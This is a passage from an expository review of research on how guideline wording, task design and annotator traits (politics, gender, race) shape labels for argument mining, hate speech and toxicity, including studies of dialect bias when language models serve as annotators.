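Beck varied the screen layout of a hate speech task and found that both the layout and the annotator's first language influenced the labels. Both effects could occur even if the layout affected speakers of every language equally. To measure whether a change in the task affects some groups more than others, researchers need at least two versions of the task and the gap between groups under each. Most published datasets include neither. Only three of the hate speech datasets surveyed in *Web(er) of Hate* report their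 annotators' political leanings.

### Four definitions of an argument

*The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining* (Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports the main experiment on this question. Argument mining is the use of software to find arguments in text. The researchers took 600 sentences from web documents, half about cloning and half about the minimum wage. They recruited 1,013 annotators in the United States and sorted them into four groups: female liberals, male liberals, female conservatives and male conservatives. Each annotator received one of four guidelines at random and labelled about ten sentences. Every sentence received 16 labels, one from each group under each guideline.

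The researchers adapted guidelines from four earlier projects so that all four sets applied to whole sentences and the same two topics. The creators of the third set had never published it, so the researchers reconstructed it from a description, and the creators confirmed that the result was close. The last three columns give the p-values for differences between groups, meaning how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

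| Guideline | A sentence counts if it | Answer options | Politics | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | states an opinion, whatever its stance on the topic | Claim, no claim | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| 2 | clearly supports or contests the topic | For, against, reject | ≤ 0.01 | ≤ 0.01 | Not significant |
| 3 | gives evidence or reasoning for or against the topic | Supporting, opposing, no argument | ≤ 0.0001 | ≤ 0.01 | ≤ 0.01 |
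| 4 | gives evidence that clearly supports or contests the topic | Accept, reject | ≤ 0.001 | ≤ 0.001 | ≤ 0.0001 |

Under guidelines 2, 3 and 4, men labelled more sentences as arguments than women did, and conservatives more than liberals. Male conservatives had the highest rates. The share of sentences labelled as arguments ranged from about 40% to 70% across all groups and guidelines, and the largest gap between two groups under one guideline was about 15 percentage points. Female conservatives were closer to male liberals than to male conservatives. Male conservatives were older on average, but a further analysis showed no sign that age explained their higher rate.

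Two conservative and two liberal annotators judged a sentence reporting that the White House had proposed a minimum wage of $10.10. Under guideline 3, both conservatives labeled it a supporting argument, while both liberals labeled it no argument. Under guideline 4, which requires evidence, all four rejected it. Under guideline 1, only the female conservative saw no claim. Each answer comes from one person, so these answers illustrate the pattern but don't prove it.

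### Did the first guideline really remove the gap?

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues tested each guideline separately. They did not test the interaction, which is whether the gap between annotator groups differed from one guideline to another. The gap can be significant under one guideline and non-significant under another even when the two gaps are similar in size.

That is a practical concern in this study. Each guideline has 2,400 labels, about 1,200 from liberals and 1,200 from conservatives. If about half the labels are positive, the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is about 2 percentage points. A gap of 3 points would then not be significant, while a gap of 6 points would be. But the two gaps differ by only 3 points, with a standard error of nearly 3, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

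That calculation treats every label as independent, as the paper's own tests do. But each person gave about ten labels, and some people say "yes" more readily than others whatever their politics, so a few such people can create an apparent group difference. In the researchers' pilot study, which used the same guidelines but could not balance the groups, liberal women labelled 71% of sentences as arguments and conservative women 64%, while liberal men labelled 45% and conservative men 46%. The main study found the reverse, with men labelling more sentences as arguments than women did. In one part of the pilot, a single annotator had supplied all the labels for a group. The main study had at least 61 people in each combination of group and guideline, so it is much more trustworthy, but its p-values are probably still too small.

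In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed POPQUORN, a dataset of Reddit comments rated for offensiveness. Earlier researchers had reported that annotator traits affected the ratings. When Maurer and colleagues gave each annotator a personal baseline, no trait had a clear effect on its own, and they think the baseline may explain why their result differed.

Even if the gap really was smaller under guideline 1, several things could have caused it. Guideline 1 has the loosest requirements for counting a sentence as an argument. It is also the only one that doesn't ask about the topic, and people's politics might affect how they judge whether a sentence supports a higher minimum wage. The answer options differed too. For guidelines 2 and 3, the tests compared all the answers, not just "argument" against "no argument", so two groups could differ because they disagreed about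 which side a sentence was on. That can't be the whole explanation, since guideline 4 had only two options and the groups still differed. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues conclude, mainly from agreement and model scores, that complexity does not explain the results, but they concede that the label rates alone might fit such an explanation.

Adopting guideline 1 might also fail to avoid group differences. Under it, the groups labelled similar numbers of sentences as claims, but their agreement about *which* sentences were claims was low. It is unclear how much of that disagreement is due to group membership, because the study has only one label per sentence from each group under each guideline. Two annotators from the same group, such as two female liberals, might have disagreed just as often under the same guideline.

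### Models trained on each group's labels

The researchers then fine-tuned BERT on each of the 16 sets of labels. Each model learned from the 300 sentences on one topic and labelled the 300 on the other. The table gives the F1 scores for guideline 2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test labels from | Trained on female liberals | Trained on male liberals | Trained on female conservatives | Trained on male conservatives |
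|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female liberals | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Male liberals | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Female conservatives | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Male conservatives | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.79 |

The scores depend heavily on who labelled the training data and hardly at all on who labelled the test data. The model trained on male conservatives' labels scored highest on every group's test labels. If each model had learned its own group's idea of an argument, the highest score on each group's labels would have come from the model trained on that group.

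The likely reason is that F1 rewards a model for saying "yes". A model that calls every sentence an argument finds all the arguments, and the share of its detections that are correct equals the positive rate of the test labels, *p*. Its F1 score is therefore

2*p* / (1 + *p*).

A model that always answers "yes" would score 0.79 when 65% of the test labels are positive and 0.62 when 45% are. Male conservatives gave the most positive labels, so a model trained on their labels would tend to answer "yes" more often. Most of the scores in the table are no better than a model could get by answering "yes" to every sentence. Under guideline 4, all 16 scores are 0.55 or lower, while always answering "yes" would score 0.57 even if only 40% of the labels were positive.

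The pilot gives direct evidence of this because it includes how often its models labelled sentences as arguments. Those trained on liberal women's labels under guideline 3 labelled 96% to 98% of sentences as arguments and scored about 0.84. One trained on liberal men's labels under guideline 4 labelled none as arguments and scored zero. The paper reports significant differences in F1 between most pairs of guidelines, and between conservative men and both groups of women. Many of these differences may reflect how often the models labelled sentences as arguments rather than how well they learned a group's judgement.

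### Models trained on the original corpus

The second model test is closer to what a developer would do. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on about 17,000 sentences from the same corpus as the 600, using the corpus's original labels. They then compared the model's output with each group's new labels.

| Guideline for the test labels | Female liberals | Male liberals | Female conservatives | Male conservatives | Largest gap |
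|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |

The gaps between groups were small, whereas changing the guideline changed any one group's score by at least 0.10. The widest gap was under guideline 1, where the label rates did not differ significantly, so a test of label rates would have poorly predicted the model's performance. A second model, MT-DNN, had slightly larger gaps of 0.03 to 0.05. Its only significant differences between groups under the same guideline involved male conservatives.

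The model had the lowest or joint lowest score on male conservatives' labels every time, even though their higher positive rate should have raised the score. This suggests a real mismatch, perhaps a larger one than the F1 scores show. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues think few male conservatives labelled the original corpus, but they inferred this from the new labels because the corpus has no record of its annotators' politics. The male conservatives in the experiment may also have labelled less consistently, which would lower any model's score on their labels.

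In either case, these gaps are between annotator groups. The researchers did not compare the model's errors across affected groups, such as people who argue for or against a higher minimum wage. Because they tested four whole definitions, their results also can't be used to estimate the effect of changing a few words in one of them.

### When annotator traits seem to matter little

Several studies have found little or no difference between annotator groups. For *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020), annotators judged whether opinions agreed that global warming is a serious concern. Republicans were only about 1.05 times as likely as others to choose "agree". In *DpgMedia2019* (2019), annotators with different political leanings gave similar ratings of partisanship in Dutch news. Wessel and colleagues found that annotators' politics shifted ratings of media bias by less than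 0.1 points on a six-point scale. However, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) describes a meta-analysis by Webb Williams and colleagues (2023) that found partisan and gender bias in both subjective and objective coding tasks.

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi et al., 2025) makes a stronger case that the text affects labels more than the annotator does. Six people had labelled each of the study's 6,920 English and Spanish tweets as sexist or not. The study used a statistical model to estimate how much these labels varied between tweets and between annotators, after accounting for the annotators' gender, age, ethnicity, education and region.

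| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet | 33.72 | 78.7% |
| Individual annotator | 5.54 | 12.9% |
| Language | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Constant built into this kind of model | 3.29 | 7.7% |

The 8% of variation that the paper's summary attributes to demographics is what remains after the first three rows, and it matches the constant in the fourth. Every logistic model of this type uses the same constant, π²/3 (about 3.29), to represent the randomness of a yes-or-no answer. The constant stays the same however much demographics influence the answers, so the model did not measure their share of the variation.

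Annotators' gender and age made no significant difference to whether they called a tweet sexist, but Latino annotators had 0.46 times the odds of white annotators of doing so. On a borderline tweet that a white annotator would label sexist 50% of the time, a comparable Latino annotator would do so 32% of the time. On a clear case that the white annotator would label sexist 95% of the time, the Latino annotator would do so 90% of the time. Some differences were far larger but hard to interpret alone. Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of white annotators, and annotators in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those in Europe. For a Black annotator in Africa, these two differences partly cancel out, leaving about 0.3 times the odds of a white annotator in Europe.

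Unsurprisingly, the tweet matters most. Almost everyone labels the plainly sexist tweets alike, and the same is true of tweets that have nothing to do with the subject, so the variance between tweets is large. Groups can still differ substantially on the tweets in between, which are also the most likely to change label when a team rewrites its guidelines. Mohammadi and colleagues analysed labels from one task and did not vary the guidelines, so their results can't show whether different wording would have widened or narrowed the gaps.

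### Opposite effects can average out

An annotator trait may have almost no effect on average because it has opposite effects under different guidelines. If conservatives label 6 percentage points more posts as offensive than liberals do under one wording, and 6 points fewer under another, the average gap is zero, but the interaction (the difference between the two gaps) is 12 points.

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of annotators' age reversed depending on which question they answered. They showed 1,000 annotators pairs of similar comments that mentioned different groups, such as two religions, and asked whether a moderator could fairly delete one and keep the other. Each annotator gave a personal opinion and then guessed the average American's answer. Compared with younger annotators, those aged 38 or older had 0.85 times the odds of accepting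 different treatment themselves, but 1.27 times the odds of saying that the average American would accept it. (The paper's text and table give opposite directions for these effects, but both show the reversal.) Averaged on the log scale, the two odds ratios come to about 1.04, so a study that pooled the answers would have found almost no effect of age.

This is a closer comparison than the one between argument guidelines, because the people and the comments stayed the same. But the two questions differ in meaning, so it isn't a test of rewording either. Asking about other people also doesn't always widen differences. When Thorn Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024), in *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, asked Democrats and Republicans how others would judge a statement, the gap between the parties shrank.

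Lerner and colleagues also trained models to predict the guesses about the average American. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, so a model couldn't score well by always predicting "yes". Again, training on a group's own labels brought no consistent advantage. On labels from non-white annotators, a model trained on white annotators' labels scored 58.4%, while one trained on non-white annotators' labels scored 55.6%. The groups' training sets differed in size, which may have affected the scores. Even when groups label differently, then, a model doesn't necessarily work best for the group whose labels it was trained on.

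The definition of a category may also affect the political gap. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled posts about the 2024 US election for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. Their ideology was most strongly related to the "speculation" labels, though only moderately (0.27 on a scale where 1 is a perfect association). The definition of speculation refers to political advantage and partisan interests, so annotators had to judge the writer's motives, and their own politics may have influenced those judgments. With only 34 annotators, a few individuals could have produced the pattern.

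Even under a single set of guidelines, a trait can have opposite effects in different groups of annotators, and these effects can cancel out. In a hate speech dataset that Maurer and colleagues analysed, neither age nor ideology had a clear effect alone. Older conservatives gave lower hate speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. In POPQUORN, hateful words affected the ratings of older annotators more than those of younger ones. The age gap might therefore depend on whether the guidelines tell annotators to judge a post by its words or by its whole message, but nobody varied the guidelines in these datasets. The analyses were also exploratory. When Maurer and colleagues split the annotators of another dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

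Interactions are also harder to detect than average effects. If a study divides its labels equally between two guidelines, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is twice that of the average gap, so researchers would need about four times as many labels to measure the interaction as precisely. A study large enough to show that politics has little effect on average may be far too small to show that its effect is the same under both guidelines.

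According to Maurer and colleagues, Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that more conservative annotators rated anti-Black posts as less toxic than other annotators did, but rated posts in African American English (AAE) as more toxic. In a mixed dataset, these differences could offset each other, so that average ratings show little sign of a political effect. A model that learned both patterns would miss more abuse of Black people and flag more harmless posts by AAE speakers.

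## Telling annotators about an author's dialect or race

Some hate speech classifiers wrongly flag posts in African American English (AAE) far more often than posts in other varieties of English. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) measured this gap in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They trained a classifier on each of two widely used sets of tweets labelled by crowd workers, and sorted the test tweets with software that estimates dialect from vocabulary. They compared AAE tweets with "white-aligned" tweets, whose words the software associates with white Americans.

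| Training data | Classifier's mistake | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Calls a tweet offensive when annotators did not | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 25,000 tweets | Finds nothing wrong when annotators did | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 100,000 tweets | Calls a tweet abusive when annotators did not | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 tweets | Finds nothing wrong when annotators did | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Both classifiers were too harsh on AAE and too lenient on white-aligned English. Yet the first was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned tweets (87.5%). This is possible because few of the AAE test tweets were labeled anything other than offensive. The classifier wrongly called 46.3% of those few offensive, and these mistakes can't exceed its total error of 5.7% of AAE tweets. The non-offensive tweets were therefore at most 5.7 / 46.3, or about 12%, of the AAE tweets, so annotators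 must have labeled at least about 88% offensive.

Some of that 88% comes from sampling, because the dataset's creators searched Twitter for words on a list of hate speech terms. But the 88% also includes any harmless tweets that annotators mislabelled, and the 46.3% excludes them.

Sap and colleagues therefore also ran the classifiers on tweets without toxicity labels. The first classifier gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. Among users who had reported their own race, the figures were 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people. This comparison assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five datasets, and all of them predicted "abusive" substantially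 more often for AAE tweets.

### What the notes contained

One possible cause is that annotators don't know the dialect. "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday", but Perspective, a public toxicity detector, scored the first sentence at 95% and the second at 6%. If annotators make the same mistake, telling them about the dialect might help.

Sap and colleagues tested this with 1,351 tweets and three versions of the task. The control version showed only the tweet. The dialect version added that software had classified the tweet as AAE, and the race version described the author as likely Black. Each version had a different group of workers (110, 143 and 81 people), and five of them rated each tweet. The table gives their answers for AAE tweets.

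| Question | Version | No | Maybe | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could it be offensive to anyone? | Control | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% |
| | Dialect note | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% |
| | Race note | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% |
| Is it offensive to you? | Control | 60.6% | 12.5% | 26.9% |
| | Dialect note | 64.0% | 12.8% | 23.2% |
| | Race note | 67.0% | 15.0% | 18.0% |

For "offensive to anyone", both notes had a significant effect. The race note seems to have had a slightly larger effect because it left fewer "yes" answers than the dialect note, but it also produced more "maybe" answers. With "maybe" counted as half a "yes", both notes lowered the average from 0.55 to 0.44. For "offensive to you", only the race note had a significant effect.

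The statistical significance is probably somewhat overstated. Workers in the race version rated an average of about 83 tweets each, so a few unusually lenient workers could have moved the result. Sap and colleagues also don't say whether they assigned workers to versions at random.

Besides identifying a dialect or race, the instructions in both versions explained that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority speaker uses them. They listed a form of the n-word and the suffix "-ass" as harmless in AAE or from Black speakers. The race version also included worked examples that gave each author's race. One was a joke about losing badly at basketball, with a Black author and the answer "not toxic". Another was "You are a MORON", with a white author and the answer "toxic".

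The experiment varied the guidelines, the display and the information about each tweet at the same time. Workers may have changed their answers because they now understood the dialect, because they had a rule about two expressions, or because the examples suggested that posts by Black authors were fine. A team that copied only the short line about the author shouldn't expect the same result.

### More accurate, or only more cautious?

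A lower rate of "offensive" labels can mean that annotators flag fewer harmless tweets or that they miss more offensive ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 AAE tweets are offensive, and that annotators without a note flag all 20 plus 22 harmless ones. With a note, they flag nine fewer, which is about the drop in the experiment, so the overall rate falls from 42% to 33%. If all nine are harmless, the false positive rate falls from 27.5% to about 16% and the annotators still catch every offensive tweet. If all nine are offensive, the false positive rate doesn't change and the annotators miss nearly half of the offensive tweets.

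*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) treats the experiment as evidence that part of the problem lies in the annotation rather than in the text. This interpretation is natural for a tweet like "I saw his ass yesterday". Applying it to the whole sample assumes that the labels were better when annotators were told about the author's dialect or race, and Sap and colleagues had no independent standard to check those labels against.

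The researchers themselves caution that workers, about three quarters of whom were white, may have held back criticism to avoid seeming prejudiced once they learned that the author was probably Black. If this were the main cause, one would expect the race note to have a clearly larger effect than the dialect note. It did for "offensive to you", but not for "offensive to anyone", where the averages were the same. But the dialect note also told workers that dialect is strongly associated with race, so the comparison can't show whether this was the main cause.

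Workers also had a financial reason to go along with the notes. The instructions warned that the researchers might limit future work for people whose answers were very different from what they wanted. Someone who had just read that certain words are harmless could guess which answers the researchers wanted.

Another problem is that the dialect software relies on words. Suppose a white user posts the n-word as an insult. If the word is typical of AAE, it raises the software's estimate that the tweet is in AAE, and the annotator then reads that the author is likely Black and that such words are usually harmless. The note would make the insult seem harmless, though it was not meant to cover such uses. Annotators could tick a box to report that the software's guess seemed wrong, but they had only the tweet to go on. Across the tweets of users who had reported their race, the correlation between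 estimated AAE and being African American was only 0.21. Many tweets contain no sign of any dialect, so this figure understates how well the software does on clear cases, but it is still a reason not to treat dialect as proof of race.

If annotators miss real abuse, some of the people harmed may be AAE speakers, who are likely to be among those that other AAE speakers insult or threaten. Attempts to correct classifiers directly have run into this trade-off. In *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021), one corrected model had few false positives for AAE on a combined hate speech dataset but missed a lot of hate speech. The labels in that dataset were inconsistent and every model did poorly on it, so the result is an example of the risk but doesn't show how large it usually is.

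People who know the dialect could supply the missing standard. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from members of a targeted group with ratings from outsiders. Outsiders rated content about Black people as more toxic than Black annotators did, and content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did. These posts were about a group rather than by its members, but the same comparison on AAE posts would show whether a dialect note brings outsiders closer to AAE speakers' judgements or makes them more lenient than AAE speakers.

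The experiment also does not measure the fairness gap. Sap and colleagues report the notes' effect only on AAE tweets, although their sample included other dialects.

They also did not train a classifier on the new labels. They showed separately that notes change annotators' labels and that classifiers trained on ordinary labels treat dialects unequally. Better labels might narrow the classifier's gap between dialects less than hoped. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that models may link AAE with abuse even after perfect annotation. This could happen if the collection method picks up more abusive posts in AAE than in other dialects, since dialect would then help the model predict the correct labels.

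### Dialect notes for language models

Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, applied the idea to language models used as annotators. They had models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers put tweets in African American English (AAE) into negative classes, such as "hate", "offensive" or "racism", more often than they did tweets in standard American English, and had a higher false positive rate for AAE.

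The researchers then added dialect to the prompts. Okpala's dissertation, *Offensive Content Detection in Online Social Platforms* (2024), which includes an earlier version of the project, describes the aim as testing whether this would reduce racial bias. Adding dialect increased the bias instead, and even more AAE tweets ended up in the negative classes.

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

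| | Sap and colleagues | Okpala and Cheng |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 334 crowd workers | Language models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3 |
| Material | 1,351 tweets from two datasets | Seven datasets |
| Task | Say whether a tweet is offensive to you, or to anyone | Detect hate speech and related categories |
| Training on the resulting labels | None | Classifiers trained on each dataset |
| Effect of dialect information | Fewer AAE tweets judged offensive | More AAE tweets in negative classes |

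The notes, questions and tweets differed as well as the annotators, so the opposite results can't be attributed only to the difference between people and machines. The outcomes aren't quite the same either, because training can magnify or reduce a change in the labels.

Okpala and Cheng's design comes closer than most to tracing how a change in the guidelines alters the treatment of an affected group. But a higher rate of negative labels does not necessarily mean a higher rate of mistakes, since some of the extra labels may be on tweets that really are abusive.

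### Identity cues in the text itself

A language model may react to an author's dialect without being told what it is. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including several versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, in two experiments.

In the first experiment, the models read short self-introductions that were identical except for the first name, and answered yes-or-no questions such as whether the person was hireable. This produced just over four million judgements. The second experiment, with about 144,000 judgements, used the same content in either standard American English or AAE. The prompts never mentioned race or dialect. The table gives the average change in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points.

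| Judgement | Black name instead of white name | AAE instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |

The names had small effects, and most were not statistically significant in any one model. 18 of the 19 models called people with Black names aggressive more often, but the average difference was 1.2 points. Dialect had far larger effects. In hiring, a Black name was a slight advantage, but AAE was a serious disadvantage.

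Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models not to discriminate by name in hiring, because outsiders can easily test for that, but have done less to prevent discrimination by dialect. The pattern fits this explanation, though the study didn't examine how any model was trained.

The figures for tone and education are hard to interpret. Törnberg points out that AAE follows its own grammatical rules and that nothing in the language justifies a penalty, but a "no" for "professional tone" might correctly predict the reaction of many employers. Toxicity is easier to interpret, because a change in grammar shouldn't make a complaint toxic. On 20 pairs of messages, the AAE version got 9.1 points more "toxic" answers on average and 15.3 points more "angry" ones. The messages all expressed frustration or confrontation, so many were probably borderline, and the gap may be smaller for everyday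 posts. The AAE versions were also created by applying nine grammatical features, which may appear more often in them than in most people's writing.

An earlier study, *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024), compared stating a speaker's identity with showing it through dialect. It either put a phrase such as "The African-American person said" before a sentence or had a language model rewrite the sentence in that group's dialect. With GPT-4-turbo, the phrase changed 2.3% of the hate speech labels and the rewriting changed 8.5%. With Llama-3-8B, the smallest model, the phrase changed more labels than the rewriting did (24.0% against 14.4%).

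Not all of these changes reflect prejudice. Rewriting sentences in British English changed 10.5% of GPT-4-turbo's labels, more than rewriting them in AAE did, and some of the rewritten sentences read like caricatures. The direction of the changes is better evidence of prejudice. Among sentences that a model had first called harmless, the African American and Jamaican versions were more likely than the others to become "hateful", with both the phrase and the rewriting.

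### Why a note might work differently on people and models

One explanation is that the note gives people information that models already have. An annotator who has never seen "his ass" used to mean "him" learns something from the note. Törnberg's models reacted strongly to AAE without a label, so a label can't add much information about which dialect the text is in. It may only make the models' existing associations with that dialect more prominent.

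The content of the notes could matter just as much. Sap's workers learned that certain expressions are harmless in AAE. A prompt that only names the dialect leaves the annotator to decide what it implies. The phrase in Malik's study gave no such guidance and sometimes made labels harsher. Researchers could test this by giving people and models the same tweets with no note, with only the dialect's name, or with the name and the explanation.

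In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets in AAE and their standard English equivalents for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models saw one tweet at a time, a bare dialect label left the bias against AAE about the same overall and slightly reduced it for two models. When they saw both versions side by side, the labels increased the bias for two of the three. The models rated traits and did not label hate speech, but the results suggest that the effect of a dialect note could depend on whether a prompt contains one post or several in different dialects.

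Kondapally and colleagues also told the models to rate both dialects fairly. This reduced the bias in side-by-side ratings and, for several traits, in separate ratings, but the results varied with the phrasing and from run to run.

A third possibility is that people soften their answers to avoid seeming racist. A model has no reputation to protect, but developers can train it to behave as if it had one, and the small advantage for Black names in hiring looks like the result of such training. If so, a note about race might make some models more lenient even where a note about dialect makes them harsher, so Okpala and Cheng's result for dialect may not hold for race.

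A prompt can also describe the annotator instead of the author. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) assigned models invented identities before having them rate posts for toxicity. Average ratings differed little between personas, but the posts that Black personas rated much lower than conservative ones did were examples of Black speakers' reclaimed, friendly use of the n-word. At least one model, Qwen, could evidently treat that use as harmless when given a suitable persona.

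## Wording effects when language models do the labelling

Teams that use a language model as an annotator put the guidelines in the prompt. Reiter and colleagues began their prompt with the definitions of offensive language and hate speech that Kern and colleagues had given to human annotators. The prompt then set the order of the two labels, listed short codes for the answers, and gave a sample tweet with its codes. The tweet to be labelled came last, and the model replied with two codes, such as "OL, NH" for offensive language without hate speech.

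Some parts of the annotation instrument are separate from the guidelines when people do the labelling, but become text in a prompt. For example, a team can show people the hate speech question on the first screen, but has to convey the same choice to a model in a sentence. Reiter and colleagues kept the definitions and basic instructions the same, so their results concern task design rather than the wording of the definitions.

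### Consistent answers that depend on the design

A common check on a model annotator is to run the same prompt several times and see whether the labels agree. This measures consistency but can't show whether a different prompt would change the labels. If something in the prompt leads a model to call borderline tweets hateful, it will probably do so in every run, so the labels will agree.

Reiter and colleagues compared 12 task designs. The model gave both labels in one answer, in either order, or gave each in response to a separate request. It labelled tweets one or six at a time, with or without a confidence score. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4, labelled the 3,000 tweets from Kern's experiment three times under each design.

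| Comparison | Median kappa |
|---|---|
| Same model and design, repeated runs | 0.91 |
| Same model, different designs | 0.76 |
| Model and the majority of human annotators | 0.54 |

The second row uses each model's most frequent label from its three runs, so random variation between runs explains little of the drop from 0.91. Llama 4 had the highest average agreement between runs, 0.97, but only 0.77 between designs. A team that chose its annotator by repeating one prompt would have preferred Llama 4 to GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4's labels agreed more across designs (0.84).

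The share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. Much of that range comes from the choice of model, since GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6% and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%. The effect of a design also varied by model. Putting six tweets in one prompt raised the share labelled hate speech for three models, by as much as 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, and lowered it for the other four. A correction worked out for one model could therefore make another model's estimate worse.

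Some of the batching effect may come from an example in the prompt. The paper prints two prompts, and the one with six tweets includes a second sample tweet, which contains a slur and is labelled "hate speech".

### Are models more sensitive than people?

Suppose a team uses these 3,000 tweets to estimate how common offensive language is. If the only uncertainty came from which tweets the team sampled, the margin of error would be about ±1.5 percentage points. When Reiter and colleagues added the variation between runs, designs and models, it grew to ±12.8 points. The total variance was 76.7 times the sampling variance for offensive language and 110.6 times for hate speech. These multiples depend on the number of tweets, because a larger sample reduces only the sampling variance. With 300 tweets, the multiple for offensive language would be about 9, although the total margin of error would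 hardly change.

For the human comparison, Reiter and colleagues reused the five screen layouts from Kern's experiment. The rates under those layouts had a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. Their abstract compares these with 5.6 and 5.7 points for models, but half of the model designs asked for a confidence score and none of the human ones did. Excluding the designs that asked for a confidence score, the model figures are 4.6 and 5.1 points, or 1.4 and 1.9 times the human ones. Consistent with this, Wessel and colleagues found that models usually reacted more strongly than people to a new definition.

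Even the narrower comparison is imperfect, because the human and model designs differed and each human rate comes from about 180 people, whose individual reactions to a layout partly cancel out. A single model is more like a single annotator. The results suggest that replacing a large panel with one model makes an estimate more dependent on the design, but they do not suggest that a model is more sensitive to the design than an individual person is.

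Testing a design on people also gives little indication of how it will affect a model. Asking for both labels together lowered people's rate of "offensive" labels by 6.0 points but raised the models' average rate by 2.7 points.

### Low confidence as a warning sign

Reiter and colleagues conclude that asking a model how confident it is can't replace comparing designs as a way to find unstable labels. For example, GPT-4o-mini's average stated confidence in its offensive-language labels was 90%, yet 27% of the tweets changed label between designs.

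The confidence scores still helped identify labels that changed between designs. When a tweet whose label changed was paired with one whose label did not, the first had the lower confidence in 68% to 93% of pairs, depending on the model and the label, where guessing would give 50%. Low confidence could therefore help a team choose which labels to check by hand.

Confidence scores don't show how far, or in which direction, the overall rate of a label would change under another prompt design. They also depend on the design. Putting six tweets in a prompt lowered the average confidence in offensive-language labels by 6.6 points, so a rule such as "review everything below 80%" would select different tweets. Just asking for confidence raised the rate of "offensive" labels by 2.3 points.

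Reiter and colleagues' evidence covers only how the annotation instrument affects the labels. They did not train classifiers on those labels or compare affected groups.

### Small changes for people and models

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, varied the wording and gave people and models the same versions. Five open models answered each version 100 times per text. Ten people answered each pairing of text and version in a subset. The table shows whether each change significantly affected people's answers in two tasks, and roughly how strongly it affected the models.

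| Change to the prompt | People: offensiveness | People: emotions | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different answer options | Yes | Yes | Strongest effect |
| Added definitions | Yes | No | Moderate |
| Request for a confidence score | Yes | No | Moderate |
| Answer options in another order | Yes | No | Substantial |
| Spelling mistakes in the answer options | No | Yes | Measurable |
| Answer options in capitals | No | No | Measurable |
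| "Be careful with your answer" | No | Yes | Fairly weak |
| "And" instead of "or" before the last option | No | No | Mostly small |

The clearest common effect came from changing the answer options, such as replacing five phrases, from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive", with a scale from 1 to 7. Part of that effect probably arises because seven numbers can't line up exactly with five phrases.

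Capital letters came closest to affecting only the models. Li and colleagues conclude that spelling mistakes and reversed answer options affect people less than they affect models, but each still had a significant effect on people in one of the tasks. The request to be careful affected people's emotion labels much more than the models'.

The statistical tests of people's answers treat every answer as independent, although each person labelled about 20 texts, so a few unusual annotators may account for some of the significant results. The largest of the five models was generally the steadiest, but Reiter and colleagues found large differences between designs in much newer models, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

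Li and colleagues also found that people's and models' answers were generally more alike when both received the same version. A team that compares a model's labels with human labels collected under different guidelines may therefore mistake an effect of the wording for a difference in judgement. Li and colleagues did not train models on the labels or compare results for affected groups.

### Different definitions, with errors by dialect

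In all of these experiments, the language model produces labels that could train another model. If a platform instead uses the language model itself to moderate posts, there is no training step, so changing the definition can directly affect moderation errors.

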